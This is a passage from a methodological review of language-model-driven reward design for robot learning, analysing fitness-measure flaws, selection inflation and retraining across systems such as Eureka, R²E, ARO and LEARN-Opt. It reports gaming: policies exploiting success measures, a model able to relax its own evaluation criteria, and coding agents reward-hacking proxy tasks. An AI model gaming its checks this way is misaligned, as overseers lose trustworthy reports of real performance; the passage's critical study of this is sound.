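The new policy starts as an exact copy of the old one when $\alpha = 1$ and from random weights when $\alpha = 0$. ROSKA mixes in random weights because a fully trained policy can be slow to adapt to a different reward. It chooses $\alpha$ separately for each reward, using 12 short training runs.

Huang and colleagues compared this with fixed values of $\alpha$ on three simulated robots. The table gives task scores, which are on a different scale for each robot.

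| Share inherited | Ant | Humanoid | Shadow Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.25 ± 1.31 | 7.24 ± 0.64 | 9.56 ± 2.17 |
| 50% | 11.00 ± 0.71 | 8.13 ± 1.47 | 15.90 ± 2.25 |
| 100% | 11.06 ± 1.13 | 6.24 ± 3.76 | 21.58 ± 5.10 |
| Chosen by search | 12.07 ± 0.60 | 9.10 ± 1.06 | 24.34 ± 2.84 |

Inheritance seems to matter a lot for the robot hand and much less for the ant. For the humanoid, copying the old policy completely gave the lowest average and by far the widest spread. The first row's figures are identical to those reported for Eureka in the main comparison. If they are Eureka's results and not a separate run of ROSKA without inheritance, other differences between the two systems could explain part of the gap.

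ROSKA outputs a policy, and that policy's score depends on more than the last reward. The winning policy in each round gets about 3,000 rounds of updates, so after five rounds it may have had up to 15,000, although mixing in random parameters erases some of what it learned. Huang and colleagues report that the whole search uses 89% as much training data as Eureka's, so the comparison doesn't favour ROSKA in total training data. But training a new policy on the final reward for 3,000 rounds is a different task, and ROSKA wasn't designed to produce a reward that works this way.

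Inheriting a policy from an earlier revision can hide a successful fix as well as exaggerate one. Suppose the robot arm raises its empty gripper because the code measures the wrong height, and the model corrects the code but training continues from the same policy. The arm may keep raising its empty gripper for a long time because it rarely grasps the cube and so rarely receives the reward for grasping. The corrected reward would look like a failure, although a policy trained from scratch might learn the task from it easily. Conversely, suppose an early reward teaches the arm to grasp, and the arm still succeeds after a later revision drops the grasping term. The final code would then wrongly appear sufficient to teach the task.

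Two additional training runs help separate these effects. One continues the inherited policy under the old reward for the same number of updates, which shows how much of the improvement comes from extra training. The other trains a fresh policy under the new reward, which shows whether the reward works without the inherited policy. As with any other fix, each needs several seeds. If these runs aren't feasible, the record should at least list every reward that trained the policy, in order, with the number of updates under each. It should also include the value of $\alpha$ at each handover and a saved copy of the policy from just before each handover.

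## When the measure that judges the rewards is itself flawed

Retraining with and without a suspected term shows whether an edit changed the policy, but telling which policy is better still requires a measure. In most reward-design loops that measure is the fitness measure $F$, which the loop uses to rank candidates. If a policy scores well on $F$ without doing the task, the loop treats the reward that trained it as a success, uses that reward as the starting point for the next round, and may return it as the final result.

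The arm that raised its empty gripper scored zero on $F$, so a reader could find its reward by checking the low scores in a log. A policy that exploits $F$ gets a high score, and few people look for failures among high scores. Wang and colleagues' warning rule can't catch such a policy either, because the rule applies only when success is below 20%.

Larger searches make the problem more likely. Suppose that one candidate in 100 produces a policy that exploits $F$ and outscores every honest policy. The chance that a search of $n$ independent candidates contains at least one is

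$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is about 15% for 16 candidates, 55% for 80 and 98% for 400. Training doesn't aim for these exploits, but selection picks them out whenever they occur. Unlike a lucky score, this kind of score tends to survive retraining with new seeds.

### A thrown package that counts as delivered

Lee and colleagues report a recent case from HumanoidBench in which a simulated humanoid is supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The benchmark's success signal is binary and depends on the outcome, such as whether the object ends up close enough to the target. Trained with a reward from Eureka's method, the humanoid threw the package to the target, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

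The reward design agent selects rewards by having its vision-language model score videos against a list of subtasks. On the package task, its policies reached 100% success within the first two rounds, but at first the humanoid leaned its torso on the box instead of using its hands. A separate rating of how well the behaviour matched the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30. It rose to 0.68 in later rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. A search that ranked candidates by success alone could not have ranked a later policy above the leaning one, which already had the highest possible score.

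To repair the reward function, the model multiplied the reward for moving the box by the contact value of whichever hand touched it less. Pushing with the torso alone then earned nothing from that term.

Across four HumanoidBench tasks, the reward design agent averaged 0.70 on the instruction rating and Eureka averaged 0.47, but Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. A reader who saw only success rates would rank Eureka higher.

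The throw may not be an exploit. HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions. Throwing the package breaks their instruction, but someone who only wants it moved might accept the throw. The rating is also a model's opinion. GPT-4.1 rated five videos per policy, four times each, while GPT-5 did the scoring during the search. Using a different model helps, but both judged videos against the same instruction and may have missed the same things. Only the reward design agent used this kind of judgement to select its rewards, so the comparison probably favours it somewhat.

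The agent's search measure averages the subtask scores, so a policy that completes six of the package task's seven subtasks but fails the one about contact still scores $6/7$, or about 0.86. The model can also reword subtasks after each round. In one revision, a subtask about placing both hands on the box became one about keeping both hands in contact with it. An early policy would probably score lower on the new list, yet the system returns the best reward from all rounds. Rescoring the saved policies with the final list would make the comparison fair.

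### Flaws that readers can find in the code

Ma and colleagues print the fitness measure for each of their 29 tasks, so readers can look for gaps without running anything. Most of these measures came from the benchmarks' designers.

One task is to open a bottle with two hands. According to the description, the hands must cooperate so that the cap does not fall, but the success condition is only `dist > 0.03`, where `dist` is presumably the distance between the cap and the bottle. A cap that came off and fell on the floor would count as a success.

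In another task, two hands push two blocks to separate goals. The measure gives 1 if both blocks arrive, 0.5 if only the left one does and 0 if only the right one does. A policy that places only the left block in every attempt scores 0.5, the same as a policy that places both blocks in half of its attempts.

In all four door tasks, the description contradicts the task's name. `DoorOpenInward`, for example, has an instruction to close an open door. The two tasks named for opening also have opposite success conditions, `door_handle_dist > 0.5` and `door_handle_dist < 0.5`. Some of these names, descriptions or conditions must be wrong, at least in print. The error matters because the language model writes the reward from the description, while the loop selects rewards using the condition. If the two conflict, a reward that teaches the instructed behavior scores zero, and the loop selects one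 that teaches the opposite.

None of this proves that a winning policy exploited a gap in the measure. To find out, someone would have to watch the bottle-opening rollouts and see where the cap went.

### The runner that people preferred

A measure without such errors can still rank policies differently than people do. In Eureka's humanoid task, the goal is to run as fast as possible, and the fitness measure is the distance gained towards a target at each step. When Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's comments, the model wrote one reward per round instead of 16.

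At one point the humanoid moved in a "duck walk" with its torso very low. The model added a penalty for a low torso, and the next policy hopped on one foot. While addressing the hopping, the model dropped the torso penalty, and the person asked for it back. That request was about the code, so the person was doing more than reacting to videos. The fitness measure has no term for posture or for the use of both legs, so a policy that hopped would get the same score as one that ran the same distance.

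Twenty students from outside the project compared the final policy with the one from Eureka's best automatic reward. Each watched one video of each policy, in random order.

| Source of the reward | Forward velocity | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic search | 7.53 | 5 of 20 |
| Human comments | 5.58 | 15 of 20 |

The preferred runner was 26% slower. If the students had chosen at random, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real. But all 20 compared the same pair of videos, so the result is evidence about those two clips. Other rollouts of the same policies might have divided the students differently.

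The experiment shows that the fitness measure leaves out something these viewers cared about. An ordinary Eureka search would have rejected the reward that 15 of 20 people preferred and logged it as an inferior candidate.

People's preference for the slower humanoid does not show that the faster one exploited the measure, because the instruction was to run as fast as possible and the faster one ran faster. It also doesn't show that the slower gait is physically safer. Ma and colleagues describe that gait as safer and more stable, but counting falls or measuring joint forces would be a better test than asking people which video they prefer.

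### When a language model also writes the evaluation

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs a fitness measure that people can easily define, and they name a stable running gait as hard to specify mathematically. For tasks like this, people can judge the policies directly. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues put human feedback on videos of the policies into the model's prompt and ask it for better rewards. Someone has to give this feedback in every round, which would take a lot of time in a search with hundreds of candidates.

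Other researchers have the language model write the measure too. The case for this is strongest when no usable metric exists, because the alternative may be no automatic search at all. A generated measure is also code, so people can read it, run it on old policies and publish it, which they can't do with an unwritten judgement. Measures written by people can also contain mistakes, as in the door tasks.

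Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ARO*, describe an early system of this kind, built on GPT-4. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes a reward function, and the software sends back any errors until the code runs.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on that reward.
3. The model writes evaluation code, which the software runs on the trained policy to collect performance data.
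4. The model reads the data, along with the reward and evaluation code, and decides whether the performance is satisfactory.
5. If it is, the search stops. Otherwise the model suggests changes for the next round.

The language model can suggest changes to the evaluation criteria as well as the reward, so a bad result can disappear because the model relaxed the test. If both change in the same round, a better score doesn't show which change was responsible.

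Chen and colleagues tested three robots on standing still, moving forward and moving backward, and list all nine results as successful. They also used 29 tasks that a language model had generated. They warn that the evaluator may reject a policy that already does the task, and that further revisions can then spoil it. To know this, they must have judged policies by some standard other than the evaluator's verdict. A wrong acceptance is harder to notice than a wrong rejection, because it ends the search and is logged as a success. Anyone checking such a system should therefore start with the policies it accepted.

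LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, builds three "analyzers" in the first round to compare candidate rewards, then uses the same three in every later round. It first trains a policy on each of eight candidates and saves the states and actions. For each analyzer, a planning agent works out from the task description what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric. A coding agent then writes one program that computes the metric and another that ranks the candidates by it. The system picks the winning candidate by majority vote among the analyzers and gives the winner's metric values as feedback to the model that writes the rewards.

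Voting helps if the analyzers make different mistakes. If each one picks the right candidate 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of the three are right 78% of the time. But all three use the same task description. If it omits posture, as the humanoid task's does, they may all pick the fast hopper.

The study checked the generated measures by scoring the final rewards with human-written metrics that LEARN-Opt had not used in its search. It also ran a version of the search that used those metrics from the start. The table shows averages from training with four new seeds. The last two columns average the results of ten searches, and each ± is a standard deviation.

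| Task and human-written metric | Simulator's own reward | Generated measures | Human-written metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 ± 0.97 | 5.59 ± 1.2 | 6.88 ± 3.4 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 ± 0.08 | 0.75 ± 0.49 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 ± 0.71 | 5.30 ± 2.50 | 7.01 ± 0.41 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 ± 0.49 | 4.46 ± 0.52 | 4.53 ± 0.33 |
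| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 ± 0.35 | 0.15 ± 0.18 | 0.16 ± 0.22 |

Performance fell a lot with the generated measures on the quadcopter and the ant, and almost not at all on the humanoid and the cabinet. On cartpole, the generated measures did slightly better than the human-written metric, though the difference was well within the spread. So a model can sometimes write a measure about as useful for the search as one written by a person.

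The study's headline results are better than these averages because they come from the best of the ten searches. On the cabinet task, for instance, the best reward scored 0.52. But the human-written metric determined which search was best, so a user without one could run LEARN-Opt ten times and still not know which reward to keep.

The study also used human-written metrics to set up the voting. On three of the five tasks, it compared the analyzers' choices with choices based on those metrics. Agreement rose as analyzers were added, though only slightly beyond three, and fell when each analyzer used more metrics. The main experiments therefore used three analyzers with one metric each. This was a sensible way to tune the system, but it meant that the metrics used in the final check had already influenced the system's design.

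This kind of test requires tasks with an obvious metric, and all five tasks have one. The evidence is therefore only indirect for tasks without one, so someone should still watch a sample of the policies that the generated measure ranks highly.

### Evidence from agents that optimise code

Finding out how often a search exploits its measure requires a second measure that the search can't use. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) uses one to study agents that repeatedly run a program and revise it based on the results. The agents could use a public set of evaluations (the proxy tasks) but not a second set that the researchers held back (the real tasks). The study covers thousands of runs with three frontier models and five agent configurations.

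On KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of optimisations improved the proxy score but not performance on the real tasks. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, 46.8% did. The share grew as agents continued to optimise, from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100.

The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, so its use of the term covers more than exploits in a reward-design loop. It would include a program that solved the public tests legitimately but was tuned too closely to them. The agents also edit the scored program directly, while a reward-design loop has to train a policy between the edit and the score. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to Eureka or LEARN-Opt. The trend is more relevant, because a language model that keeps revising against the same score may produce more and more improvements that exist only on that score. Detecting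 them in a reward search would require a held-out measure.

Asking the agents to criticise their own work did not reliably reduce hacking. It lowered hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and made hacking worse in some settings.

### What to record about the measure

The four systems described here differ in who writes the measure and in what the model that writes the rewards can learn about it.

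| System | Author of the measure | Changes during the search | Feedback to the reward writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | mostly benchmark designers | none | scores during training |
| ARO | GPT-4 | possible in any round | suggested changes |
| LEARN-Opt | language model | none after the first round | winner's metric values |
| Reward design agent | GPT-5, from a human instruction | subtasks can change each round | scores and written criticism |

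A paper could publish the same information in an entry like this:

```
search measure:     full code or judge's prompt, with all thresholds
author and date:    person, benchmark or model; before or after first results
changes:            old and new versions, round, reason, rescored policies
model's access:     code, score, written criticism or nothing
other uses:         stopping the search, tuning it, choosing between runs
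held-out measure:   definition, date fixed, results for winner and others
```

Two papers can use the same name for different measures. For the cabinet task, Ma and colleagues count a drawer as open beyond 0.39, while the LEARN-Opt study uses a threshold of 0.35 and averages over the steps of an episode. A drawer that stops at 0.37 therefore counts as open only under the LEARN-Opt threshold.

Measures often change, and Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, shows why. AlphaEvolve evolves programs with language models, and if the score is a weighted sum, it may concentrate on one part and ignore the rest. The guide recommends lowering that part's weight and says that finding good weights may take two or three trial runs. This is reasonable advice, but it makes the final measure depend on what earlier searches exploited. If a paper omits the trial runs,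 readers will think that the first version of the measure worked.

Google Cloud recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see. This makes it harder for the model to write something that targets a particular threshold or bug, but a model that receives the score after every attempt can still learn what raises it. The record should therefore list the model's access to the code and its access to the score separately.

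The same guide recommends validating winners on held-out data after the experiment. For a reward search, that could mean testing with new seeds or starting positions, which would reveal a reward that works only under the search's own conditions. In LEARN-Opt, for example, the ant's average speed was 6.27 with the training seed from the search and 5.30 with new ones. But new data with the same measure would not catch the thrown package, because a package that lands on the target counts as delivered under every seed.

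That takes a different measure, such as the share of steps in which both hands touch the package, or the greatest height the package reaches. The simulator already has the positions needed to find the height, so measuring it on saved rollouts would take little computation. Researchers should choose the new measure before they see the winner, or they may settle on one that the winner happens to pass. They should also report the results for several high-scoring candidates. If the runner-up pushes the package and the winner throws it, the problem is in the ranking.

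A held-out measure can serve as an independent check only once. If the winning reward function fails and the researchers choose the runner-up because it passes, they have used the measure for selection and need a new one to check the runner-up.

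## How the winning reward was chosen, and how far its score can be trusted

Once researchers use a score to pick the winning reward, that score is no longer an independent check on it. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so the winner's score is usually too high even when the measure itself has no flaw. The size of the error depends on the number of candidates, the noise in their scores and whether anyone repeated the training with the winning reward.

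### Parents, winners and scores

"The best reward" can refer to three choices: the reward that the model revises next, the reward that the paper reports, and the training run or saved policy that supplies the reported score. In Eureka, the reward that the model revises next can be worse than the reported one because it is chosen only from the latest round. The reported score comes from new training runs that were not used in the search.

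In R²E, Chang and colleagues keep a pool of the five best rewards so far and choose parents from it. A new candidate replaces the pool's worst member if it scores higher. Every prompt after the first round includes the pool's top reward, sometimes with another member chosen at random. At the end, they take the top reward as the output and train with it on five seeds.

In the loop that Wang and colleagues built for the grid worlds, the model always revises its latest reward, and the loop reports the last revision instead of picking a winner.

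| Choice | Eureka | R²E | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next parent | best of the latest 16 | best so far, sometimes with another from the pool | latest reward |
| Reported reward | best of all rounds, then best of five searches | best so far | last revision |
| Runs behind the score | five new runs | five new runs | one full run per search |

The loop doesn't choose the final reward by comparing candidates' scores, so a lucky result can't inflate the winner's score through selection. But the last revision may be worse than an earlier one, and the loop has no check for this. However, if a probe run reaches 95% success, the loop stops searching and trains that reward in full.

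### What the pool of past winners adds

When Chang and colleagues removed the pool and showed the model only the previous round's best reward, the search became unstable on both tasks they tested. Pool size also seemed to matter. On the task of making a simulated ant run, the score fell from 7.26 with a pool of five to 5.55 with a pool of 12 and 3.84 with a pool of 16. They attribute the drop to larger pools supplying weaker parents.

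The last figure is odd. A search that stopped after its first round of 16 candidates scored 4.83. A five-round search also keeps the best of its first 16, so its winner's score during the search can't fall below the first round's best. The search with the pool of 16 may have started with a worse first round, or a poor reward may have won because of a lucky score. The ± values in the paper apparently come from retraining each winner, so they don't measure how much a second search's result would have differed.

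A pool can also preserve lucky scores. In Eureka, a mediocre reward that does well in one lucky run becomes the parent for one round. In R²E, such a reward stays at the top of the pool until another candidate beats its recorded score, and it appears in every prompt until then. Retraining the pool's members between rounds would correct most of this but would require extra training runs.

R²E had the best average score on all six tasks in one of its two benchmarks. Its average across those tasks was 2.49, compared with 1.46 for Eureka, on a normalised scale where the human-written reward scores 1. About four fifths of that gap comes from the cabinet task, where R²E scored a perfect 1.00 and the human-written reward only 0.12, which gives R²E a normalised score of 8.1. Capping each task's normalised score at 3, as Ma and colleagues did for their headline figure, would reduce the averages to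 1.64 for R²E and 1.44 for Eureka.

### How much picking the best inflates a score

Call a candidate's true quality $Q$ the average score it would get over endlessly many training runs. The search sees one noisy score,

$$S = Q + \varepsilon.$$

If $Q$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $q$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $e$, then the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q^2+e^2}$. The best of $K$ scores lies, on average, $m$ of these standard deviations above $\mu$, where $m$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. This maximum is about 1.77 for 16 candidates, 2.43 for 80 and 2.97 for 400.

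Only part of this lead is real. A candidate with score $S$ has an expected true quality of

$$\mu + \frac{q^2}{q^2+e^2}\,(S-\mu),$$

so the remaining fraction of its lead, $e^2/(q^2+e^2)$, is luck. Multiplying that fraction by the winner's average lead gives the inflation:

$$\frac{e^2}{q^2+e^2}\cdot m\sqrt{q^2+e^2} \;=\; \frac{m\,e^2}{\sqrt{q^2+e^2}}.$$

The table uses an average candidate of 50 points, with $q=10$ and $e=5$.

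| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70 | 66 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 77 | 72 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 83 | 77 | 6.6 |

A larger search still finds a better reward, and the inflation grows slowly. The balance between $q$ and $e$ matters more than the size of the search. If all 80 candidates were equally good ($q=0$), the winner would still score 12 points above the average candidate.

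The formula assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution. This is reasonable for Eureka's first round but not for later rounds, where all 16 candidates are revisions of the same parent. Such candidates tend to be similar, which makes $q$ smaller and gives luck more influence on which one wins. If $q$ fell from 10 to 3 points among them, the inflation from picking the best of 16 would rise from 3.9 to 7.6 points.

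Chang and colleagues report evidence of this narrowing. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the candidates from their cautious "Guardian" prompt averaged 18.8 and varied very little. Those from the "Explorer" prompt, which asks for new ideas, averaged 4.9 and varied the most. Their schedule drops the Explorer prompt from the final round, so the last candidates to compete are probably the most alike.

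The opposite effect occurs if later rounds are much better than earlier ones, because the early candidates then have little chance of winning and a search of 80 behaves like a smaller one. The formula is therefore a rough guide for an evolved search, and readers could check its assumptions against a saved list of every candidate's score.

### What retraining corrects

Training again with the winning reward on new seeds gives scores whose noise had no part in choosing it. The average of these new runs is an unbiased estimate of $Q$, as long as the researchers report it however it turns out. With $e=5$ and five new runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

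Retraining can't correct a flawed measure. Let $B$ be the credit that the measure wrongly gives a candidate, as it did when the humanoid threw its package:

$$S = Q + B + \varepsilon.$$

Retraining with new seeds changes $\varepsilon$ but leaves $B$ unchanged. If $B$ also varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of $Q$, the best score among 80 candidates is about 10 points too high on average. Retraining removes about five of those points, and the rest can be detected only with a held-out measure.

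### Eureka's final evaluation

Ma and colleagues train each final reward in five new runs and do the same for the human-written rewards. This is a sound way to stop a lucky search run from becoming the published score.

The Eureka experiments also use the benchmarks' own settings for the learning algorithm, which were tuned to make the human-written rewards work well. This should favour the human-written rewards, but Eureka tries hundreds of candidates under the same settings and keeps what works, so its winners suit those settings too. Booth and colleagues found that rewards can be overfit to one algorithm and its settings, so a comparison under a second set of settings would be useful.

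The reported score is an average over five runs, each scored by its best of ten checkpoints. Although every method gets ten checkpoints, this rule can inflate some methods' scores more than others', because a policy whose performance varies more benefits more from it. For example, if two policies both average 60% success, with standard deviations of 2 and 10 points across independent checkpoints, their best of ten would average about 63% and 75% respectively.

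This could favour Eureka. Ma and colleagues observe that training with its rewards is, on average, less smooth than training with the human-written ones, perhaps because of the tuned settings. Their curves combine many runs, so the size of the effect on individual scores is unclear. Reporting the final checkpoint's score as well would show this. Alternatively, they could choose a checkpoint using one set of test episodes and score it on another.

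Ma and colleagues average the five searches in only one ablation, where they consider the average more informative about how the language model's behaviour changes. Elsewhere they take the best search, and it is unclear whether they picked it before or after the new training runs. If they picked it afterwards, its score is again slightly inflated. For example, if the five winners truly differ by 5 points and single runs are noisy by 5 points, the inflation is about 1 point.

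The confidence intervals for the two-handed tasks come from 100 training runs, five for each of 20 final rewards. They are good evidence that these rewards beat the human-written ones on average, but they don't show how often a new search would find rewards as good.

Eureka also tried up to 400 candidates, compared with one human-written reward. The template-based method from *Language to Rewards* got five runs of 16 samples, or 80 in total, although Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both had tried the same number. These differences weaken the claim that the model writes better rewards than experts do, because an expert with time for hundreds of attempts might also improve. They don't undermine the narrower claim that Eureka found better rewards than those shipped with the benchmarks.

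The search budget can even change whether R²E scores higher than the human-written reward. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the human-written reward scores 6.33 on the ant task, and the table gives R²E's score at different budgets.

| Rounds of 16 candidates | Total candidates | Ant score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.83 ± 0.31 |
| 3 | 48 | 5.76 ± 0.19 |
| 5 | 80 | 7.26 ± 0.46 |
| 7 | 112 | 7.68 ± 0.68 |

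R²E scores below the human-written reward when it searches 48 candidates and above it when it searches 80. A different search, with five rounds of four candidates (20 in total), scored 6.08, higher than three rounds of 16. Extra rounds may therefore help more than extra candidates, or the difference may be due to luck. A single score reported without the search budget leaves out information that decides which method looks better.

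### How much depends on the reward

The inflation formula needs an estimate of how much scores vary because of the reward and how much because of training. Wang and colleagues combined five rewards with five seeds, for 25 runs per task, on two simulated robots as well as the two grid worlds.

They calculated the variance due to the reward as

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{reward}} = \frac{MS_{\text{reward}} - MS_{\text{rest}}}{5},$$

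where $MS_{\text{reward}}$ measures how far apart the five rewards' average scores are, and $MS_{\text{rest}}$ measures the variation left after accounting for both reward and seed. They set negative results to zero. With one run for each pair, the remainder mixes pure chance with cases where a reward suits some seeds better than others. The table shows each share of the variance with its 95% interval.

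| Task | Reward | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

Only the DoorKey result is clear. With only five rewards and five seeds, the reward's share on the other three tasks could be anywhere from nothing to more than half. An earlier version of the analysis varied the seed for one fixed reward and the reward for one fixed seed, and it gave training seeds a "share" of 276% on one continuous-control task and 440% on another. Shares above 100% are possible because a single fixed reward or seed may be unusual, so Wang and colleagues added the crossed design.

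If the point estimates are right, one training run is enough to tell a good reward from a bad one on DoorKey but is little help on Hopper. When each candidate gets its own seed, the fraction of the winner's lead that comes from luck is one minus the reward's share, or about 4% on DoorKey and 93% on Hopper. These fractions assume normal distributions, which fit DoorKey poorly because most of its success rates are near 0% or 100%.

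On DoorKey, where the reward matters most, a small error bar can mislead. Someone who generated one good reward and trained with it ten times could publish a success rate with "± 0.3", the spread across training seeds mentioned earlier, even though the method often fails.

### Other ways to spend the same budget

Revising a reward takes more training than accepting the first draft, so Wang and colleagues tested other ways to use the same 4,500 episodes. One alternative, *best-of-3*, takes three independent drafts from the model, tests each in a probe run of 500 episodes, and trains with the best one for 3,000. All figures are mean success rates over ten seeds in the original, short-prompt experiments.

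| Use of 4,500 episodes | Model calls | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training on the environment's own reward | 0 | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| Longer training on one draft | 1 | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three drafts | 3 | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Diagnosis and revision | up to 4 | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Longer training clearly can't replace a generated reward on these tasks. It is less certain how much revision adds to selection. The gap between the last two rows is 5.3 points on DoorKey-8×8 (95% interval −3.8 to 21.4) and 26.6 points on KeyCorridor (−2.6 to 54.8). On a third task, UnlockPickup, both methods reached 24.3%.

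A simple calculation suggests why choosing among drafts works so well on DoorKey. A single draft with standard training averaged 58.3%. If 58.3% of drafts solve the task completely and the rest fail completely, the chance that at least one of three works is

$$1 - (1-0.583)^3 \approx 0.93.$$

That is almost equal to the observed 92.3%. The same calculation for KeyCorridor, where one draft averages 31.2%, gives 67%, somewhat above the observed 60.1%. Drafts there divide less clearly into successes and failures, and choosing by a short probe may select the wrong one. Training a single KeyCorridor draft for longer did nearly as well as choosing among three, so some of those drafts probably needed more training time rather than replacement.

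Another control combined selection with revision. The model wrote two drafts, the loop kept the better one, and the model then wrote two revisions of it using only its results, with no warnings. The loop gave each of the four rewards a 375-episode probe run and the best one a full 3,000-episode run. The total of four calls and 4,500 episodes matches the diagnostic loop's maximum. Both methods used the longer prompt.

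| Task | Diagnosis and revision | Four-call population |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 94.6% ± 6.3 | 98.4% ± 2.1 |
| KeyCorridor | 46.5% ± 37.5 | 61.7% ± 41.1 |

The small population had the higher average on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.15 and 0.34). Wang and colleagues call the methods competitive and caution that this control is not a reproduction of Eureka. With the longer prompt, the diagnostic loop's KeyCorridor result was also below the 52.1% from the first drafts it revised. Across three language models and two tasks, no gain over first drafts with the same prompt remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

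The Hopper results would mislead if the baseline were not given as many training episodes as the loop. The original diagnostic loop used 1,600 episodes and reached a return of 525, which beats a baseline trained for 1,000 episodes (453) but not one trained for 1,600 (882).

How a study counts episodes can affect a comparison in the same way. In one chart by Wang and colleagues, revised rewards reach 80% success sooner than human-written ones on both DoorKey tasks. The chart covers only the final training run, as they state, and excludes up to 1,500 probe episodes, so it shows how quickly a finished reward trains a policy rather than how quickly the whole method solves the task.

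### Rankings that change during training

A reward that helps a policy early in training may guide it poorly once it has some skill, so a candidate's quality may not be the fixed number it has been treated as so far. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RHYVE*. They saved a policy partway through training, trained a copy of it briefly with each of several rewards, and compared the copies on the same task measure. All the copies started from the same policy, so a lucky start couldn't favour one reward.

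The main test compared three hand-designed rewards for the cabinet task. When test runs started from weak policies, the ranking was unstable or favoured a reward with plenty of early guidance. A reward closer to the actual task consistently ranked first once the runs started from more skilled policies. With longer runs, it ranked first earlier, but those runs took more compute.

A loop that ranks candidates by short probe runs may therefore favor rewards that give quick early progress. More seeds won't help, because every probe of that length has the same bias. Full training would still give the chosen reward an accurate score, but the loop might have discarded a better candidate. A record of the selection should include how long each candidate's policy had trained and how well it was performing when the loop compared the candidates.

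The same study shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. Wu and colleagues compared training only on the task-focused reward with schedules that start with the easier reward and then switch. The table shows average success scores from eight seeds.

| Training | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task-focused reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Short warm-up, then abrupt switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
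| Warm-up twice as long, then abrupt switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, then smoothed switch | 0.314 | 0.036 |

Every method lost more than half of its best score by the end. The smoothed switch ranked second by best score and third by final score. When Wu and colleagues gave the task-focused reward as much extra training as the comparisons between rewards would have used, its best score rose to 0.339 but its final score was 0.019. A longer run has more chances to reach a brief peak, so a fair comparison needs equal training time as much as an equal number of checkpoints.

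Three methods that reselected the reward on every new ranking during training had best scores between 0.051 and 0.113, about half or less of what the task-focused reward achieved alone, without any selection.

To avoid tuning the switch to the test seeds, Wu and colleagues also chose schedules on one group of seeds and tested them on another. For the hand-designed rewards, they chose the short warm-up, which scored 0.394 on the new seeds, so there is no sign that the original 0.389 was inflated. For one set of rewards written by a language model, the schedule chosen on the first group of seeds had no warm-up, although the warm-up did slightly better in a separate comparison on eight seeds. One table gives this set's held-out score as 0.298, and another gives 0.125 for what appears to be the same test. Readers could tell which is right from a log of individual runs.

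These results come mainly from one task with large differences between seeds. Every method reached the top score on a ball-balancing task and failed on a cube-stacking task, so ranking the candidates by that score would be meaningless on either task.

### Repeating the whole search

Retraining a winning reward shows how good that reward is, but testing how well the method works requires repeating the whole search, with new replies from the language model, a new selection and a new final training run. Wang and colleagues do this in their main experiments, where each of the ten seeds has its own generated rewards. They list the mixing of two sources of variation as a limitation, but it is an advantage for judging the method, since anyone who uses the method will face both.

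The variance shares show how little repeated training can achieve alone. Set the variance of a single result at 100, and treat everything except the reward's share as independent luck in each run. Averaging five runs of one DoorKey reward leaves a variance of

$$96 + \frac{4}{5} \approx 97,$$

while averaging five separately generated rewards, with one run each, leaves $100/5 = 20$. Even on Hopper, where the reward seems to matter least, the figures are about 26 and 20. (The shares describe generated rewards without selection among many candidates. The winners of long searches may differ less from each other.)

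Eureka runs five searches per task, which is a good start, but it reports only the best result and so discards most of the information. The best of five normally distributed results is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the winning scores from separate searches have a standard deviation of 10 points, the published result is about 12 points above what a single search should be expected to deliver. The published result fairly describes what five searches can find, provided the paper states the compute used for all five. But it is only one observation of the five-search procedure on each task, so the averages over 29 tasks are more reliable than the results for individual tasks.

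Publishing all five results would let readers work out what to expect from a smaller budget. Sort the results of $n$ searches from worst to best as $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The average best result from $k$ of them is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,x_i,$$

because $x_i$ is the best of a group of $k$ whenever the other $k-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ results below it. If five searches ended at 40, 55, 60, 70 and 90, the expected best is 63 for one search, 74.5 for two, 81 for three and 90 for all five. A reader who can afford one search should plan for 63, not 90.

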